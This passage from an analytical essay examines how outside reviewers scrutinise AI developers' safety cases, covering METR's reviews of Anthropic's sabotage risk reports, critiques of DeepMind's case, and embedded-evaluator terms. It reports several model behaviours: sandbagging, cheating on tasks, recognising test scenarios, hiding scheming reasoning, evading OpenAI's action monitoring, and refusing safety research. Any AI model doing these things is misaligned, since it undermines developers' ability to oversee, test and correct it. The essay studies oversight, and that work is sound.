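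The first of the three counter-cases is an objection to DeepMind's reliance on tests, on the grounds that the stealth tests overlap, the tests of situational awareness are narrow, and DeepMind has not proved that the model wasn't "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. The second is an objection to DeepMind's reliance on human oversight, because an AI can work faster than people can check, and supervisors get tired, hurried and too trusting of machines. The third is that testing a product is never enough by itself. Aircraft and car makers also have to show that their organisation and working methods are sound.

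The third counter-case and the demand for proof that the model wasn't sandbagging would both count against almost any inability argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing peculiar to DeepMind. Another of their objections is much more specific to this case. A useful product needs situational awareness, so DeepMind is working to give its models an ability that its safety case relies on them not having. They wanted the case to specify what behaviour would show that the argument no longer held.

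They also list breaches of the rules for their preferred notation, including the "or" in the second part of the argument. That complaint seems weak, since the "or" gives DeepMind its back-up.

The reviewers spent much of the four person-months on work they thought DeepMind should have done, such as describing the system and analysing how it could cause harm. They write that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing material before going further. The lack of a system description would then have been reason enough to reject the case, and DeepMind would have had to do the missing work. Instead, the reviewers did it themselves and had to guess at facts that DeepMind knew.

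### Asking Anthropic questions

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of taking harmful actions of their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work on the report. Anthropic gave METR the full text, a critique by its own stress-testing team and samples of test data.

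METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about scheming in its "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model penalised for this might learn to hide such thoughts. Anthropic first replied that there had been negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

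METR asked because it wanted to know more about something its assessment depended on, and it had not yet identified a flaw. Anthropic, which had the training records, found the problem. This is only one example, but it supports letting reviewers raise a doubt before they can explain it. Anthropic's answer then gave METR a reason for one of its main published objections, that the model might pursue bad aims without ever writing about them, so clean-looking reasoning would prove little.

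METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. An earlier draft of its review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 issues were not in the published version.

METR had permission to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether they agreed with the answers, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next. It also could not publish the checklist answers, although Anthropic let it mention the one about training pressure. METR reviewed everything Anthropic had redacted, judged the redactions reasonable, and persuaded the company to publish a summary of one redacted passage that mattered to the argument.

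### Doubts with hardly any reasons

In February 2026, METR began reviewing a similar report about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk was very low but not negligible. It adds that METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

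Reviewers give detailed reasons for most of their objections. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it used different detection methods for the two. METR also suspected that the model could recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring.

METR gave almost no grounds for a few of its objections. Anthropic had written that poisoned training data would "struggle to compete" with any significant quantity of clean data. METR replied only that Anthropic hadn't spelled out its reasoning and that the statement wasn't obviously true. It made the same reply to a sentence about misalignment spreading from one copy of the model to another. Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped both objections, along with two significant issues and four other minor ones. METR could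 probably have said more if Anthropic had insisted, so these examples don't show that it couldn't give reasons. But Anthropic evidently didn't need them to respond.

A third objection of this kind remained after the report was revised. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests. Along with more specific points, METR wrote that the evidence as a whole did not "convincingly add up". METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the revised report, still gives METR's view of that claim as "uncertain".

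Confidentiality sometimes hid METR's reasons for withdrawing a doubt. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR first objected that this result meant little unless the cause was known. Anthropic then privately told METR something about the cause, and METR removed the objection. Readers can see that the explanation satisfied METR, but they can't judge whether it was adequate.

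Access also gave METR a new doubt. Anthropic privately admitted problems with the method of one set of experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model's true performance was probably lower than reported, which was slightly reassuring. But METR now thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught. METR could give a sound reason for this doubt, but it could not say which experiments were affected.

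### One survey seen from outside and inside

The link between access and reasons is clearest in METR's criticism of a staff survey. Anthropic's main evidence for its claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research was that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. METR criticised the survey in its February review, relying mostly on what Anthropic had published. After Anthropic sent it the questions and an account of the follow-up conversations, METR returned to the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

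| | What METR could say at first | What it could say with the questions and follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Five of the 16 at first gave a worrying answer, and changed it after Anthropic contacted them | One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no" |
| Follow-up | Contacting only those five may have put pressure on them | The summaries gave no sign of strong pressure |
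| Choice of answers | Nothing | The lowest choice was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent |
| Wording | Nothing | A heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" |

The choice of answers was the most serious problem. An employee who thought there was a 40 per cent chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought it impossible, so the result was compatible with a good deal of worry among the staff. Nobody could have known this from the published total. Even METR believed after its first round of questions that all five people had changed their answers, and it learned otherwise only when it looked into the survey again.

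Access also helped Anthropic, because seeing the summaries made METR less suspicious of the follow-ups. Without the summaries, METR could have gone on suspecting pressure indefinitely.

METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Assurance 2.0 would call Anthropic's claim unsupported. In its summary, METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

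METR also published a second version of this review, based on small corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would say that one person had never answered directly, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR kept its larger complaint that the survey was given too much weight.

The two reviews of Opus 4.6 took about four weeks and nine weeks. Both appeared when the model was already in public use, so they could improve Anthropic's reports but not delay the model's release. METR gives the dates of its work but not the total hours, so the four person-months spent on DeepMind's case are the best available figure for how much work a review takes.

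### Who decides what reviewers may publish

A reviewer who has a reason may not be free to state it. In 2026 Anthropic had the right to veto both of METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 and to remove sensitive details. It made little use of either power. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor, and publicly disclosed the change. Anthropic had also let METR announce that it was reviewing the sabotage report, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had followed.

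Other companies' terms vary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI published agreed excerpts from evaluators' reports and had the final say over what went into its system cards, the documents it issues with new models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and then a public one. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts, the companies could decide which of their secrets appeared in the public report but had no editorial control. METR also stated that the public report left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

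In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI for three weeks. They read internal code and found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. Reviewers with only a published safety case probably could not have found it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings and the public got a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

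When reviewers get deeper access, the public can end up seeing less of their reasoning. In November 2026, METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, after about eleven weeks with what it called "unprecedented access to internal data". It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR acknowledged that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk. Public readers had to trust METR's judgement on those points, much as a board would have to trust an unexplained doubt, although METR had reasons and Anthropic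 had seen them.

Anthropic has offered better terms under a separate arrangement. It gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own risk staff and gave up the right to block what they publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It can still ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, who do narrower reviews, need permission to publish.

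### Reasons that need access

An outsider can always object that a developer has not shown something. Anyone who reads DeepMind's paper, for example, can see that it doesn't define severe harm. But only someone who has seen the company's records can say that a survey miscounted an answer or that training put pressure on a model's reasoning. A rule that accepted only specific faults as reasons would therefore favour developers, especially those that publish very little. The reviewers could cite CrowdStrike against DeepMind's premise about human oversight because DeepMind had written that premise down. They would have had nothing so definite to contradict if the company had announced only that its model was safe.

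The published reviews support this with some exceptions. The CrowdStrike objection was specific and needed no access, and METR could catch Opus 4.6 cheating by running the model itself. Outsiders seem able to find faults in a developer's reasoning and in the behaviour of a model they can use, but faults in the developer's evidence are much harder for them to see. The sample is small, and almost everything known about the benefits of access comes from one reviewer's work with one company.

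Reviewers with access to a developer's full report may still need to object that it leaves something unexplained. After ten weeks with Anthropic's full report in 2025, METR complained that the company hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR listed this as one of three significant issues that remained.

A reviewer could abuse such objections, since every safety case lacks some information. DeepMind could run tests for years without proving that its model never sandbagged. The reviewer should therefore have to explain why the missing information matters to the claim, as the FDA requires of its reviewers when they ask a company for more data. METR did this with the survey by pointing out that "below 50 per cent" could mean anything from no risk to a very large one.

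The developer would then have to supply the information or leave its claim unsupported. It would not have to make the information public. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a company with secret evidence should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. They also worry that criticism like theirs will discourage companies from publishing safety cases. A duty to disclose would reduce that risk, because a company could no longer avoid criticism by saying less.

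Disclosure will matter more for models that a company never releases. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 largely because people had used the model for months and METR had run its own tests. METR says that without this outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some of its objections as critical. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discussed a model that was somewhat more capable than any the company had released and that it meant to keep for internal use. Outsiders can't test such a model or observe how it behaves in public use, so unless the company gives reviewers access, the only reason they can give for their doubts may be that the company hasn't shown them enough evidence.

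## What company policies and laws ask of reviewers

Anthropic already asks some of its outside reviewers whether it has given them enough information. The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect in July. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. An external review under the policy has to cover:

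- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
- whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claim and, if so, why
- what else Anthropic could do to reduce the risks

Reviewers are explicitly required to give reasons for only one of these four items, disagreement with a key claim. Suppose B is the report's claim that the developer tested its model at full strength. A reviewer who writes "B is false" has to say why. A reviewer who writes "the report doesn't list the model's tools, so nobody can assess B" is commenting on the information. The policy doesn't require further reasons for that comment, though it already contains one.

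"I am not convinced by B" is harder to classify under Anthropic's policy, because a reviewer can be unconvinced by a claim without disagreeing with it. The policy has no rule for such a doubt, so it doesn't require the reviewer to drop it or the company to look into it. A reviewer could probably report it as a weakness in the reasoning.

Reviewers also have to say whether they accept Anthropic's justifications for removing material from the public version, and give reasons if they don't. They must also say whether any of the removed material matters to their disagreements. Readers can then learn that a reviewer has a further reason for disagreeing, even if they can't see what it is.

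### When Anthropic has to ask for a review

Anthropic calls external review an experiment and has promised only to work towards making it routine. A full review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that readers of the public version couldn't tell whether they agree with its conclusions.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross even an earlier, lower threshold for automated research, according to Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates. The current rule would therefore not have required METR's reviews of that model.

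Newer models may be closer to the threshold. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed within a year. That doesn't establish whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, not with the previous year. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and so whether this review requirement applies.

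Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report. The trustees must also approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can complain if the public version leaves out too much.

### What happens after an objection

The rules on external review do not require Anthropic to answer an objection, revise its report or hold back a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trustees must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

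The timing also weakens the reviewer's position. The two executives approve the report before the board gets it. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so a review could appear 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board's own review, and may later require this.

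Outsiders can sometimes raise doubts earlier, because Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts to comment on drafts. Before the executives decide, it gives them any comments it has received, so a doubt raised at this stage can still affect the decision. These experts don't have to cover the four topics of a formal review.

Anthropic makes a stronger promise to employees who report that it may have broken the policy. It will promptly investigate, correct any breach it confirms, and record its findings, and the employee can remain anonymous. Outside reviewers who object to the argument in a Risk Report get no such promise, even if they give detailed reasons. A suspected breach may be more urgent than a dispute over evidence, but a duty to investigate and record an answer would suit both. Anthropic has revised its reports after objections from METR, so this duty would mostly formalize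 what it already does.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. A developer then couldn't ignore an objection that the third party took seriously. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

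### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company and can see some of its internal systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

The companies' negotiating position was less generous, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. People familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators shifted within days. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was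 not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published ten days later, said evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks of its models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of terms for evaluators, and METR has the most generous. Evaluators at the middle level get less access than METR but have similar publication rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

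At the two higher levels, then, Anthropic can't suppress a conclusion it dislikes, but it can remove some of the supporting reasons. The redactions in METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

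These terms protect Anthropic's secrets, and a reviewer who wanted to keep a private test from the company would need a different agreement.

### When the reason comes from an employee

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks differ a good deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though the company will also publish some findings.

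Apollo has the task most like reviewing a safety case. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers' controls:

- Training did not encourage it.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

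In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

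The terms are stricter for what OpenAI employees say. Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that the testers had only two days to work. If Apollo couldn't find the schedule in the records it can see, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm this. That requirement protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but the request could reveal who had talked.

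Employees may also find it hard to talk to Apollo. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak to the evaluators. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

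These limits matter most for a reviewer who is uneasy but can't yet say why, and who may need an ordinary conversation with a tester to find out. A reviewer who already suspects a particular fault can ask for the record that would show it. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the OpenAI agreement, proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. Evaluators will probably be unable to do either for many claims. Apollo's reports on OpenAI can cover such claims, because they are to include questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

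### Government rules

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. In that voluntary accord, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be keeping that promise, but not the stronger one its chief executive, Sam Altman, made earlier that month to give evaluators the same access as employees.

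The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, set up a scientific panel of independent experts and legally requires it to give reasons when it issues a formal alert about a model. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 90, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for being treated as a systemic risk. The alert must be "duly reasoned" and describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

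The panel has to explain its suspicion but not prove it. "Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than the one the shuttle engineers faced. The panel gives its reasons to the regulator rather than the developer, so it could describe a private test without revealing it to the company.

The Commission decides how to respond to an alert. It may demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, and it can eventually require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It may also do nothing. Alerts are also not well suited to every doubt about a safety case. A panel member who thought that B lacked evidence would have found a gap in the developer's argument, which is not obviously a concrete, identifiable risk. To send an alert on the first ground, the panel would have to connect that gap to something the model might do.

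The table compares what reviewers have to explain under these arrangements, and who can read it.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer explains | Who receives it | Can the reviewer publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Disagreements with key claims and with redactions | Anthropic and the public | Yes, except confidential information |
| METR inside Anthropic | Its conclusions about risk, with evidence | Anthropic and the public | Yes, after redactions that METR may publicly question |
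| Apollo inside OpenAI | Its methods, conclusions and limitations | OpenAI and the public | Yes, after redactions and with limits on what staff have said |
| EU scientific panel | The facts and reasons behind an alert | The AI Office | Article 90 does not address this |

### What auditors and the industry propose

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that the Forum's member companies use or have considered, not standards they must meet. It recommends that reviewers of a whole safety argument trace the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion, looking for weak inferences, unstated assumptions and missing steps. This in effect asks reviewers to give reasons for their doubts, because each of these faults belongs to a particular part of the argument.

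Someone reviewing test methods can also give reasons for doubt without much access. One of the Forum's examples is whether capture-the-flag exercises measure real attacking ability or only skill at puzzles. In the hacking case, a reviewer could raise this doubt about A after reading a description of the exercises.

The Forum's account of repeating tests is more useful to a reviewer who can't name a fault. Assessors usually choose to repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger level. If the danger level is 20 tasks and the model solved 19, a reviewer could reasonably ask for a rerun without suspecting a particular mistake. The reviewer would need a better reason if the model had solved only 12. A company's rules could require a rerun of any result near the danger level when a reviewer doubts it, even if the reviewer gives no reason.

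Brundage and colleagues would standardize more of the process. Every audit report would state its scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company could correct factual errors before publication but could not unduly influence the conclusions. Auditors would also set their own criteria and measurements rather than only check the company's. A reviewer could then object both that the model might exceed the danger level of 20 and that 20 was the wrong level.

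Each report would also give one of four levels of assurance, with lower levels meaning that the auditor relied more on what the company said. At the highest level, auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and the next one as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor who raises no objection at the lowest level may not have seen the records that would have prompted one.

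They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It might also be well placed to keep a record of each auditor's sound doubts and false alarms.

Another of their proposals deals with doubts that a developer has already answered. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stopped being true. Suppose a reviewer complains that testers gave the model no web browser, and the developer answers that the released version won't have one either. The auditor accepts B on that condition. If the developer adds a browser three months later, the finding lapses, and the developer has to defend B again even if nobody objects.
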